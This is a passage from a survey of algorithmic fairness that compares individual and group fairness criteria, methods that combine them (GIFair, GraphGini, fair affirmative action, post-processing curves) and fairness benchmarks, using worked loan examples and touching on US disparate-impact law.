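Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, shows why a similarity measure can't by itself determine whether a model is fair. One imaginary university trains a model to predict which applicants will succeed. The model learns from the admissions committee's past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university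 can write down a similarity measure under which its model meets the Lipschitz condition, so distinguishing the two cases requires a prior moral judgement about the use of race.

Asking a panel of people to judge similarity doesn't avoid the problem. A larger panel averages out random errors, but it reproduces more precisely any bias that most panellists share. Fleisher adds that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions office can't decide between an applicant with better grades and one who overcame more hardship, and a few extra marks for either wouldn't settle the choice. If the two were equally qualified, a few extra marks would break the tie, so they aren't equal, and no single number describes how far apart they are. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is a useful tool but can't serve as the definition of fairness.

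Wu and colleagues relate both kinds of fairness to American employment law. They link group fairness to disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class, and individual unfairness to disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a characteristic such as race. The match is loose, since an employer who treats two equally qualified applicants of the same race differently breaks the Lipschitz condition without discriminating by race. But setting separate thresholds for each race could reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites Justice Scalia's prediction of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since decided to stop enforcing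 that part of the law, which Congressman Scott criticised in a letter to its chair. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including its guidelines on employee selection, is unconstitutional. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines and that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Supreme Court is also due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions.

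### Base rate tracking

If the similarity measure causes so much trouble, perhaps a group criterion can do the same work without one. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, makes this case for a criterion called base rate tracking. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model predicts, such as repayment. Base rate tracking requires that

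average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Eva divides this into two requirements, that the difference between groups' average scores be no greater than the difference in their base rates and that it be no smaller. The first is a Lipschitz condition for groups, where the distance between two groups is the difference in their base rates. The Lipschitz condition for individuals has no counterpart to the second requirement, since it never requires a model to treat different people differently.

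Here is how four sets of scores for the twenty applicants fare.

| Scores | Difference in average scores | Difference in repayment rates | Base rate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0.20 | 0.20 | Met |
| Every score in B is 0.15 too low | 0.20 | 0.05 | First half fails |
| Scores shifted by 0.10 in each group to reach parity | 0 | 0.20 | Second half fails |
| Everyone gets their group's average score | 0.20 | 0.20 | Met |

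In the second row, the bank's records leave out rent payments. A Lipschitz condition that measures similarity by the recorded scores can't reveal the error, but base rate tracking can, once the bank has seen who repays. The third row shows that base rate tracking rules out statistical parity whenever the groups' base rates differ. In Binns's terms, base rate tracking is a group criterion that accepts the recorded differences. This fits the claim that the main division is not between group and individual measures.

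The two conditions overlap, but neither implies the other. For the twenty applicants, any rule that meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 also meets the first half of base rate tracking, because the earth mover's distance and the difference in base rates are both 0.20. But in the earlier example, the members of one group all score 0.50 and the other group is split evenly between 0.30 and 0.70. Their base rates are equal, yet an individually fair rule could accept 10% of one group and nobody from the other. That rule would violate base rate tracking applied to the chances of a loan.

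Eva's main argument is that base rates give a principled distance between groups, but nobody has one for individuals. The bank could use a second model to find out which features predict repayment and build the similarity measure from those. It would then need to know whether the second model is fair, and testing that with the Lipschitz condition would require another similarity measure. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and produce different measures. Letting applicants choose how the bank compares them wouldn't help much, because someone might choose a measure that hides a bias against them.

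Base rates have a similar weakness, however, because they depend on which outcome the bank records and how accurately. In the earlier policing example, scores that match the biased arrest records pass the test, although the groups' true reoffending rates are equal. Eva replies that such criteria assess a model's predictions, not how others collected the data, but an advocate of the Lipschitz condition could say the same about a biased similarity measure. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare.

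### People whom group averages overlook

Eva considers six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted the Lipschitz condition to catch. Four involve treating a group worse, either openly or through a stand-in such as a postcode. Base rate tracking detects these if the groups' base rates are similar. It may miss them if the base rates differ, but Eva expects that a similarity measure built from predictive features would also treat the groups as different and miss the same cases.

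In the other two cases, the lender harms particular people, and base rate tracking alone can miss it. A lender might approve a minority's weakest applicants to give the group a bad record, or refuse one well-qualified member of the majority to rebut complaints from the minority. If the bank swaps the scores of B's best and worst applicants (0.70 and 0.15), B's average stays at 0.425. Eva concedes this, but argues that other group criteria would reveal the pattern if it affected many people.

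In a group of ten with the threshold of 0.60, the swap reduces the share of B's expected repayers who get loans from 31% to 18%. But if B had 10,000 members with the same spread of scores, swapping one pair would lower that share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The strong applicant who lost a loan would have an obvious complaint that no group statistic could support. Ben-David and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they require individual unfairness to leave finite evidence. Such a complaint needs only two people whom everyone agrees are alike, not a complete similarity measure. This partly answers Eva's main argument.

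In the last row of the table, every applicant in A gets a score of 0.625 and every applicant in B gets 0.425. These scores satisfy base rate tracking and calibration, since 62.5% of A and 42.5% of B repay. But they depend only on group membership, so two people with identical files get scores 0.20 apart if they are in different groups. The example also weakens Binns's pairing of equal calibration with raw similarity, because calibration doesn't guarantee that people with the same record get the same score.

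Equalised odds is the natural candidate for another group criterion that could catch this. For scores, it requires repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise. The group-average scores fail it, with a difference of 20 points among repayers, but the accurate individual scores also fail, with a difference of 18 points. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that scores can meet both base rate tracking and equalised odds only if the groups' base rates are equal or every prediction is perfect. A bank that insists on base rate tracking will therefore nearly always fail equalised odds, so a failure doesn't distinguish careful scores from crude stereotypes. The Lipschitz condition does distinguish them easily here, provided the similarity measure ignores group.

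Fleisher describes a college that vets its majority applicants carefully and admits the same proportion of minority applicants at random. The group statistics look fair because the admission rates are equal, but hard-working minority applicants lose places to weaker ones. A similarity measure based on qualifications shows the problem, because applicants with nearly the same record get different results.

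Averages can also hide differences between subgroups defined by two attributes. Suppose A and B are the same size, each half men and half women, and a bank accepts 60% of A's men and B's women but only 20% of A's women and B's men. The acceptance rate is still 40% for men, for women, for A and for B. The bank could compare all four combinations, but adding five age bands makes twenty, and further attributes soon make the groups too small for reliable rates. An individual fairness criterion doesn't require a list of groups in advance.

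Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, examines what follows if base rate tracking must hold for every possible way of dividing people into groups, including groups of one. A person who repays has a base rate of 1, so their score minus their base rate can't be above zero. A person who defaults has a base rate of 0, so their difference can't be below zero. Base rate tracking requires the two differences to be equal, so both must be zero, and the model must predict every person's outcome perfectly. Applying this group criterion to ever smaller groups therefore ends up requiring perfect accuracy, which is much harder to achieve than treating similar people similarly.

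### Tying similar treatment to the true outcome

Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, build accuracy into an individual criterion. They compare each person with counterparts who differ only in sensitive attributes, and require that

D(y, M(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′), for person x and every counterpart x′

Here y is the true outcome of person x, M(x′) is the prediction for the counterpart, and K is a fixed multiple. Because the distance from x to itself is zero, the prediction for the actual person must equal y. The predictions for the counterparts must be close to y and therefore close to each other, which gives the Lipschitz condition within this small set of people. A model that gives everyone the same answer fails unless everyone has the same outcome.

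Li and colleagues also prove that a stricter version, in which every counterpart gets the correct prediction for the real person, implies statistical parity and equal error rates. The proof applies to an augmented population that contains every person once with each value of the sensitive attribute, always with the same true outcome. The groups in that population therefore have equal base rates, so the guarantee does not carry over to real groups with different base rates.

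Their experiments show the difference. They made copies of each training record with other values of the sensitive attributes and trained a neural network to predict the original outcome for all the copies. The results below are averages over Adult, COMPAS and a set of 1,000 German credit records.

| | Ordinary network | Network trained for accurate fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 87.4% |
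| Same prediction for all counterparts | 93.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct, with the same prediction for all counterparts | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Statistical parity gap, augmented population | 4.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Statistical parity gap, real population | 10.5 points | 11.1 points |

The training made predictions more consistent without losing accuracy, but it did not narrow the gap between real groups. An older method, SenSeI, gave the same prediction to all counterparts for 99.4% of people and had a parity gap of 5.8 points, but its accuracy was lower, at 85.1%.

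The criterion can also be fully met only if applicants' records determine their outcomes. If 60% of applicants with identical records repay and 40% default, a model can satisfy the criterion for at most the 60% who repay, even if all the applicants belong to the same group.

Biased outcomes are the larger problem. Li and colleagues note that past practices may have favoured privileged applicants, but their criterion treats the recorded outcome as the truth. If police arrest only half of one group's reoffenders, accurate fairness requires the model to predict that the other half will not reoffend. The same problem arises in their study of Ctrip, a Chinese travel company. They predicted the type of room service customers received, treating spending and booking habits as sensitive attributes. Training for accurate fairness raised the share of customers with a correct and consistent prediction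 from 35% to 63%. But if Ctrip had already given some customers worse service because of their habits, the predictions counted as correct would include that discrimination.

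## Methods that pursue both criteria at once

A bank that wants a smaller gap between groups and consistent treatment of similar people can train its model for both. The usual method adds up three quantities and makes the total as small as possible:

total loss = prediction loss + λ_G × group penalty + λ_I × individual penalty

The prediction loss measures how far the predictions are from the true outcomes. The group penalty grows with a difference between groups, such as the statistical parity gap, and the individual penalty grows when similar people get different results. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a typical individual penalty, which multiplies the difference between each pair of people's results by a factor that is larger for more similar pairs, then adds up these products. The bank chooses the weights λ_G and λ_I.

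Suppose the bank starts by giving each of the twenty applicants a chance of a loan equal to their score. It can then change the chances in two ways, by shifting group A's down and group B's up by the same amount, or by squeezing everyone's towards the overall average of 52.5%. The prediction loss is the average squared change from the scores, and the group penalty is the square of the parity gap. The individual penalty is the squared difference between the chances of two people with the same score, one from each group. The table shows the best result for several sets of weights.

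| λ_G | λ_I | Parity gap | Difference between equal scores | Spread of chances within each group, compared with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 points | 0 points | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 points | 16.0 points | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 points | 19.5 points | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 points | 4.8 points | 63% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 points | 0.7 points | 49% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 13% |

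With only the group penalty, the bank raises one group's chances of a loan and lowers the other's, so people with equal scores get different chances. The individual penalty discourages this, so the bank makes everyone's chances more similar instead. Heavy weights on both penalties lead back towards a lottery, where scores hardly affect who gets a loan. In the last row, both kinds of unfairness have almost disappeared, but the applicant in A with a score of 0.90 has a 57% chance of a loan and the applicant in B with a score of 0.15 has a 48% chance.

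Each row is a point on the Pareto frontier because no other combination of shifting and squeezing improves one of the three quantities without worsening another. To trace the frontier for a real model, researchers train it many times with different weights and discard every version that another version beats. The result is approximate because training a neural network doesn't always find the smallest total. Adding up weighted penalties can also miss parts of a frontier that bend inwards.

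### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to combine the criteria, which they called fair affirmative action. It enforces parity between groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment across groups. The inputs are a similarity measure, the two groups and the cost of each possible decision for each person. The method then has four steps:

1. Match each member of the disadvantaged group with members of the other group, keeping the average distance between matched people as small as possible. A match can be a lottery, such as a 70% chance of one person and a 30% chance of another, and similar people must have similar lotteries.
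2. For each member of the other group, add the cost of a decision about that person to the cost of the same decision about the people matched with them.
3. Choose decisions for the other group that minimise these combined costs and meet the Lipschitz condition.
4. Treat each member of the disadvantaged group like their match.

Both groups end up with the same acceptance rate, and the Lipschitz condition holds within each group. The condition can fail for two people from different groups, but Dwork and colleagues proved that the average violation is no larger than the average distance between matched people.

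The twenty applicants are easy to match because everyone in B has a counterpart in A who scores 0.20 higher. As before, the bank breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, and L = 1. A pair is profitable only if its average score is above 0.60, so the member from A must score above 0.70. The most profitable rule gives both members a chance of a loan equal to the A member's score minus 0.50, or zero if that is negative.

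This rule accepts 14.5% of each group. The most profitable rule without parity accepts 27.5% of A and 11% of B, so parity lowers A's rate by 13 percentage points and raises B's by 3.5. It also reduces the bank's expected profit by 37%. At a score of 0.70, an applicant in B has a 40% chance of a loan and an applicant in A has a 20% chance.

In this example, the method gives the same result as adding 0.20 to B's scores before measuring similarity, so people who reject that adjustment will reject the matching too. The matching also relies on distances between people in different groups, which are the hardest to determine. If the groups are very far apart, the guarantee allows such large violations that it offers little protection. The proposal remained theoretical, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues list no dataset for it.

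### Learned representations

Zemel and colleagues (2013) applied the joint objective to the data instead of the decisions. Their method takes people's features, groups and outcomes and produces a new description of each person for later models to use. It learns a small set of prototypes, or imaginary typical applicants, and describes each real applicant as a mixture of them. An applicant's mixture might be 70% one prototype and 30% another, with closer prototypes getting larger shares.

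The training objective has three parts: the mixture must predict the outcome, each prototype must have the same average share in both groups, and the person's original features must be recoverable from the mixture. Equal shares produce statistical parity because each person's prediction is a weighted average of the prototypes' predictions. If one prototype has a prediction of 0.8 and another 0.3, and both groups are on average half of each, both groups have an average prediction of 0.55. Similar people are at similar distances from the prototypes, so their mixtures and predictions are also similar.

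Liu and Wong, in *Adversarial Learning of Group and Individual Fair Representations* (2024), object that this method pursues individual fairness only indirectly. The reconstruction term keeps each person's new description close to their old one, but no term compares the results of two similar people, so little prevents the other two terms from overriding similarity. On default settings, the method's new descriptions scrambled the order of women in the Adult data.

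Liu and Wong's own method, GIFair, makes the comparison directly. It has four parts, all of them small models that learn together:

- An encoder turns each person's features into a new description.
- A classifier predicts the outcome from that description.
- A group adversary looks for the rule that gives the two groups the most different average answers.
- An individual adversary looks for the rule that gives each person and their nearest neighbours the most different answers.

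In each round of training, GIFair first improves the two adversaries, then changes the encoder and classifier to reduce the sum of the prediction loss and the adversaries' success. It leaves out the sensitive attribute and finds each person's neighbours by Euclidean distance between the remaining original features, so the encoder can't make people look alike simply by changing who counts as a neighbour.

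The adversaries can guarantee limits on how unfair any later model that uses the new descriptions will be. If the best possible group adversary can produce a difference of only 5 points between the groups, no such model can have a larger statistical parity gap, because it would itself be a better adversary. The same reasoning limits how inconsistently a later model can treat neighbours. But the guarantee requires the best possible adversary, and training may only find a weaker one. Liu and Wong acknowledge that adversarial training isn't guaranteed to converge.

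They also noticed that the individual loss was much smaller than the other two and so had less influence on training. Their "focal" variant replaces the fixed weights with (1 − loss)^γ, which gives a smaller loss a larger weight. With γ = 5, a group loss of 0.30 adds 0.050 to the total and an individual loss of 0.10 adds 0.059, so the two have about the same influence. But a group loss of 0.40 adds only 0.031. A program that minimised this formula exactly as printed could therefore lower the total by making the groups more unequal, unless it held the weights fixed during each training step.

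Liu and Wong tested GIFair on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, with race, sex and age as the sensitive attributes. They compared it with an ordinary classifier and four methods that learn fair representations: Zemel and colleagues' method, LAFTR (which targets group fairness), iFair (which targets individual fairness) and DualFair. DualFair targets both, but its individual criterion compares each person only with a version of themselves in the other group. Liu and Wong averaged results over five training runs for each choice of weights.

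On German Credit, with accuracy at about 76%, the best older method had a parity gap of at least 3 points, compared with about 2 for GIFair and about 1 for its focal variant. At the same accuracy, consistency among ten nearest neighbours was 0.792 for the focal variant and about 0.772 for the best older method. iFair also reached 0.79, but only with accuracy below 74%. These figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't show that one model had both the smallest gap and the best consistency. In the direct comparison of the two criteria, GIFair reached a consistency of 0.786 with a gap of 2 points.

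The German Credit test set has 300 people, about 80 of them in the protected age group. Changing one decision in that group changes the parity gap by more than a percentage point, so the lead over older methods amounts to decisions about one or two people. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the small test set.

The effects were larger in the COMPAS case study. When Liu and Wong trained GIFair for accuracy and individual fairness only, it predicted that 47% of African American defendants and 29% of others would reoffend. Adding the group fairness penalty changed these figures to 40% and 38%. They also compared predictions for pairs of defendants who differed only by one day in the time between arrest and screening. When they trained GIFair with the group penalty but not the individual one, 14 such pairs got different predictions. Adding the individual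 penalty reduced this to one pair.

On German Credit, GIFair's focal variant reached its highest accuracy, about 76.5%, only by giving up some group fairness. GIFair also requires retraining everything, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues estimate takes 30 to 60 minutes on Adult or COMPAS.

### Replacing lotteries with curves

Small and colleagues start from the lotteries that achieve equalised odds, which give all applicants in a middle band of scores the same chance of acceptance. They replace that fixed chance with a curve that rises steadily from 0% to 100% as the score increases. For each group, the method searches for a lower threshold, an upper threshold and a curve between them, so that the groups' acceptance rates match among repayers and among defaulters. It needs only past scores, groups and outcomes, so a bank can use it without retraining its model.

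The simplest curve consists of two straight lines, and smoother versions use quadratic, cubic or fourth-order polynomials. Small and colleagues choose each curve to have the same area under it as the lottery with the same thresholds. That would preserve the acceptance rate if applicants' scores were spread evenly, but real scores aren't, so each type of curve needs its own search for thresholds. The fourth-order curve rises all the way only if its average height between the thresholds is between 40% and 60%.

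In the loan example, if group A's chance of approval rises linearly from 0% at a score of 0.50 to 100% at 0.80, its rates match group B's to within a percentage point.

| Score in group A | Chance under the lottery | Chance under the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.60 | 51% | 33% |
| 0.65 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

A higher score now always helps between the thresholds, and the Lipschitz condition holds within A with L = 3.3. No value of L satisfied it under the lottery. But the outcome is now random for five of the ten applicants in A, up from three.

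Small and colleagues tested the method on the 2003 credit scores and on COMPAS. The table compares the lottery with the fourth-order curve. The last column shows the curve's steepest slope, measured as the change in someone's chance per point on the 100-point score.

| Data and group | Accuracy with lottery | Accuracy with curve | Steepest change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, white | 82.42% | 82.43% | 2.7 percentage points |
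| Credit, black | 81.48% | 81.48% | 9.2 percentage points |
| Credit, Asian | 82.54% | 82.55% | 6.4 percentage points |
| COMPAS, white men | 67.40% | 67.38% | 7.5 percentage points |
| COMPAS, white women | 67.60% | 67.58% | 8.0 percentage points |
| COMPAS, African American women | 67.55% | 67.57% | 7.2 percentage points |

With either method, the remaining differences in equalised odds were below 0.03 percentage points for every group in the table. The curves therefore remove the jumps with almost no additional loss. The comparison doesn't include the loss from imposing equalised odds, because the lottery already incurs it. Both methods use less of the information in the other groups' scores to match the rates of the group whose scores predict worst.

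The group with the least informative scores keeps a hard threshold, and Small and colleagues leave this group out of their results tables. In the credit data, the group is Hispanic applicants, who have no chance of a loan with a score of 29.5 and are certain to get one with 30. In COMPAS, it is African American men, whose threshold is 48. The Lipschitz condition still fails for these groups. Equalised individual odds also fails, because a white applicant can have a 30% chance of a loan but no Hispanic applicant can.

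For some groups, the curves also randomize decisions over a wider range of scores. The lottery for white applicants covers scores from 25 to 50, while the fourth-order curve covers 7.5 to 63.5. For black applicants, the range narrows from 23.5–85 to 14–32. Applicants from different groups can still have different chances even if their scores are equal.

Reject-option methods, another kind of post-processing, change even fewer decisions because they adjust only cases whose scores fall in a band around the threshold. Benítez-Peña and colleagues discuss a 2019 version that uses such adjustments for both group and individual fairness, but they say it requires a lot of computation.

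### Methods for graphs

A graph neural network makes predictions about a person using their own data and data from the people or items they are linked to. For example, a bank might link customers with similar payment histories. These links create another source of bias because people often have more connections within their own group, so the model combines their data mainly with that of other group members.

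Some of these networks simplify a large graph by keeping only the people who seem most important to the prediction. *Fair Graph U-Net* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping equal numbers from each group. Because this can push out someone who would otherwise have stayed, the method chooses at random among many rankings that satisfy the group rule, with probabilities that spread the loss of position evenly. Wang and colleagues report better fairness than earlier methods on three datasets, with comparable predictions. Their individual criterion is that people should share the loss caused by group fairness equally, which is not the same as treating similar people similarly. They attribute the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured arrangements that leave the worst-off as well off as possible. But their formula penalises any departure from the average loss, even when someone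 loses less than others.

GraphGini keeps closer to similar treatment. Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPHGINI*, base it on the Gini coefficient, another name for the Gini index. Instead of benefits, it compares people's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each person before making its final prediction. Their measure of individual unfairness is

Gini = Σᵢⱼ S(i, j) · |zᵢ − zⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ |zᵢ|)

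where zᵢ is the embedding of person i, n is the number of people, and S(i, j) is the similarity of two people, from 0 to 1. The bars add up the absolute values of the numbers in the list. Without S, this would be the ordinary Gini coefficient, and any difference between people would count as inequality. With S, differences between similar people count most.

Suppose three applicants have one-dimensional embeddings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.1. The ordinary Gini coefficient is 0.24, and the similar pair accounts for a fifth of it. When each pair's difference is weighted by its similarity, the coefficient is 0.06, and the similar pair accounts for more than two-thirds of it.

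Training by small steps requires a smooth formula, and the Gini coefficient has corners wherever two embeddings are equal. Sirohi and colleagues therefore train with a substitute:

substitute = ½ Σᵢⱼ S(i, j) · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. They present this as an upper limit on the Gini coefficient, so that reducing one would force down the other. It isn't always a limit. For two applicants with a similarity of 1 and embeddings of 0.5 and 0.6, the Gini coefficient is 0.045 but the substitute is only 0.010. Halving every embedding also cuts the substitute by three-quarters and leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. The substitute is in fact a standard penalty that older graph methods such as InFoRM also use, so GraphGini's individual term is less new in practice than its name suggests. (The paper prints the term with a minus sign, which would reward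 unfairness. The results suggest that this is a misprint.)

GraphGini's group criterion is also unusual, because it requires each group to have the same level of individual unfairness rather than the same acceptance rate. Sirohi and colleagues point out that an employer who hired all the men and none of the women would meet this criterion, since the employer would treat everyone within each group alike. They rely on the individual criterion to prevent this, which works only if the men and women are similar in the recorded data.

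The group term takes its inspiration from Nash social welfare, a rule that chooses the outcome with the largest product of people's benefits. A product punishes inequality because one very small benefit makes the whole product small. If G and H are the two groups' levels of unfairness, measured with the substitute, GraphGini's group penalty is

(G − H)² / (G × H) = G/H + H/G − 2

The penalty is zero when the groups' levels are equal and grows as their ratio moves away from 1. For levels of 2 and 1, it is 0.5. Minimising the penalty doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, in which no group could gain unless another lost, although Sirohi and colleagues argue that it does. The penalty is zero if both groups have a level of 2, even though a level of 1 for both would be better for everyone. The network could reduce the penalty by treating the better-off group worse, and only the individual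 term discourages this.

GraphGini first trains an ordinary network for accuracy. It then retrains with all three loss terms, using a layer that gives more influence to links between similar people. GradNorm sets the weights automatically, which avoids a tedious search. It compares each loss with its starting value and adjusts the weights until all three losses shrink at similar rates. For GUIDE, an earlier graph method with both aims, Sirohi and colleagues used an individual fairness weight of 0.000005 on one dataset and 0.0000001 on another. These weights are so small because the penalty adds up differences over more than a million pairs. GradNorm's weights balance rates of improvement, but a bank may have reasons to care more about one criterion.

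The main tests used three datasets: 30,000 credit customers grouped by age, 14,821 people from Adult grouped by race, and 66,569 users of the social network Pokec grouped by age. Two people counted as similar if they shared many connections. The table shows results for the simplest of three network designs, averaged over five runs. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Individual unfairness is the substitute measure, in thousands. The group ratio is the less fairly treated group's unfairness divided by the other group's, so 1 is ideal.

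| Dataset and model | AUC | Individual unfairness | Group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, ordinary network | 0.68 | 39.02 | 1.32 |
| Credit, GUIDE | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Credit, GraphGini | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Adult, ordinary network | 0.77 | 369.11 | 1.29 |
| Adult, GUIDE | 0.73 | 33.19 | 1.00 |
| Adult, GraphGini | 0.73 | 20.50 | 1.00 |
| Pokec, ordinary network | 0.77 | 951.72 | 6.90 |
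| Pokec, GUIDE | 0.73 | 55.05 | 1.11 |
| Pokec, GraphGini | 0.74 | 27.60 | 1.00 |

Across all three datasets and network designs, GraphGini had 20% to 89% less individual unfairness than GUIDE, and its AUC was no lower. The 89% reduction was the only one above 50%, and it depended on the automatic weights. With fixed weights, GraphGini scored 1.82 on the same data, close to GUIDE. On Adult, GraphGini's AUC was 0.04 to 0.07 lower than an ordinary network's.

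Because the substitute shrinks when all the embeddings shrink, these reductions may overstate how much more alike GraphGini treats similar people. A second experiment defined similarity by people's attributes and measured the Gini coefficient itself in six or eight clusters of people per dataset. GraphGini had a lower coefficient than GUIDE in 40 of 60 comparisons, often by a small margin. On the credit data with the simplest network, for example, the coefficient in one cluster was 0.0763 for GraphGini and 0.0800 for GUIDE, while in another cluster GUIDE's was slightly lower. These results support a modest advantage for GraphGini. Neither experiment's results include a statistical parity or equal opportunity gap, so they don't show whether GraphGini narrows differences in who gets a favourable prediction.

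The journal version of *GraphGini* (Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on theory. It argues that the Gini coefficient is more robust than the Lipschitz constant, which a single pair of people can determine.

### The field in 2026

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work that formally combines group and individual fairness and kept 16 papers. Nine change the training, four change the data and three change the outputs, with one paper counted in two categories. The remaining paper is Binns's philosophical argument. All nine that change the training use penalties like those in the joint objective.

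Most of the evidence comes from the same few datasets. In the review's table, Adult and German Credit each appear in nine of the 16 papers and COMPAS in eight. The review's text gives a figure of about 20% of studies for each dataset, but this seems to be its share of all dataset uses. Image and text datasets are rare. Results on the same dataset are still hard to compare because the criteria differ. GIFair measures the statistical parity gap and the consistency of neighbours, while Small and colleagues measure equalised odds and the steepness of a curve within each group.

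The review found public code for nine of the 16 papers (56%). The true figure is somewhat higher, because the review lists no code for Small and colleagues' method, although their paper links to the code. Only one of the papers systematically analyses how fairness and accuracy trade off against computing time. Nearly all the methods assume that the developer knows everyone's sensitive attributes during training, but regulations or missing records often prevent this.

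Benítez-Peña and colleagues also found little guidance on choosing the weights or relating them to legal and institutional requirements. The weights are hard to interpret, and nobody could have predicted the gaps in the loan example from them alone. A bank can more easily defend a choice between the resulting models than a choice of weights, because it can see how many points of one kind of unfairness it is accepting to reduce the other.

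## How benchmarks test methods built for each criterion

Readers can't reliably compare fairness methods using the figures in the papers that introduced them. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that five papers reported accuracies from about 68% to about 85% on the Adult census data. The papers used different methods but also cleaned and split the data differently, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the differences in accuracy.

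A benchmark puts every method through the same procedure, usually in these steps:

1. Choose the methods, and add an ordinary model trained only for accuracy as a baseline.
2. Choose the datasets and sensitive attributes, and prepare each dataset in the same way for every method.
3. Choose the measures of accuracy and fairness.
4. Split each dataset into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final scores.
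5. Try several settings for each method and keep the one that does best on the validation set.
6. Repeat everything with different random seeds, which change the starting point of the training and often the split.
7. Report the average over the runs and their spread, usually as a standard deviation.

The rule for "best" in step 5 is not obvious, because a setting that narrows the gap between groups may also lower accuracy.

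The measures chosen in step 3 limit what a benchmark can show. If a benchmark measured only accuracy and the statistical parity gap, the bank's pair of thresholds, 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, would rank well above the single threshold, but the results would not show that the pair gives some applicants with equal scores opposite decisions.

### Benchmarks of tabular methods

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) compares methods that change how a model is trained. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, most of them tables in which each row records one person's features. All the benchmark's fairness measures compare groups.

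Before testing any method, Han and colleagues trained an ordinary model on ten random splits of each dataset to see whether there was a gap to close. On Adult, the statistical parity gap between men and women was 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On a census task about who moves house, the gap was only 0.2 points, so no method could show an improvement there. On German Credit, which has 1,000 people, the gap was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could seem to halve it through a lucky split.

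Han and colleagues found that HSIC, which penalizes any statistical dependence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, gave the best overall balance of accuracy and group fairness. Few earlier papers had used it for comparison. For most methods, a heavier fairness penalty predictably narrowed the gap between groups, but results for adversarial debiasing varied so widely that the researchers could find no consistent trade-off. On tabular and image data, fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training, so a single run is weaker evidence about fairness than about accuracy.

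*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) covers a wider range of methods. Four of its ten methods change the data, five change the training, and one changes the outputs. It scores methods on seven versions of group fairness and averages the results over five random seeds. It measures a violation as the largest relative difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. Among the twenty applicants, the single threshold accepts 60% of A, 20% of B and 40% overall, so the violation is 0.5.

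This measure depends heavily on how finely one divides people into groups. On a task about public health coverage, an ordinary network had a violation of 0.05 when each person belonged to one of two groups, but 0.48 when the groups were combinations of several attributes. Results also depend on the type of output being scored. When Defrance and colleagues scored yes-or-no decisions, Error Parity, which sets a separate threshold for each group, matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 78.8%. When they scored probabilities, its AUC was about 70%, compared with 81% for the ordinary network and 63% for Zemel and colleagues' learned representations.

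Methods that change the training process tended to improve every group measure, even when they targeted only one. Methods that change the data did so less often, and they rarely reduced the gaps between groups to very small values.

Defrance and colleagues also tested methods on records of 856 school pupils with two sets of labels: people's guesses, based on a few facts about each pupil, about whether the pupil would succeed, and the real results. All methods were trained on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the real results, where the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse. Most benchmarks have only one set of labels, so part of the accuracy that fairer models appear to lose may be agreement with biased labels.

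ABCFair includes no individual measure, and Defrance and colleagues list its restriction to differences between groups as a limitation. This matters particularly for Error Parity, which sets a separate threshold for each group. They cite an earlier finding by Cruz and Hardt that methods that change the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off than separate thresholds applied to a good enough model. Separate thresholds can therefore do very well in a group benchmark even though they fail the Lipschitz condition for every value of L.

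*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also used group measures, because the existing methods target group fairness. It tested 17 methods on eight tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and worsened both fairness and predictive performance in 25%. Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

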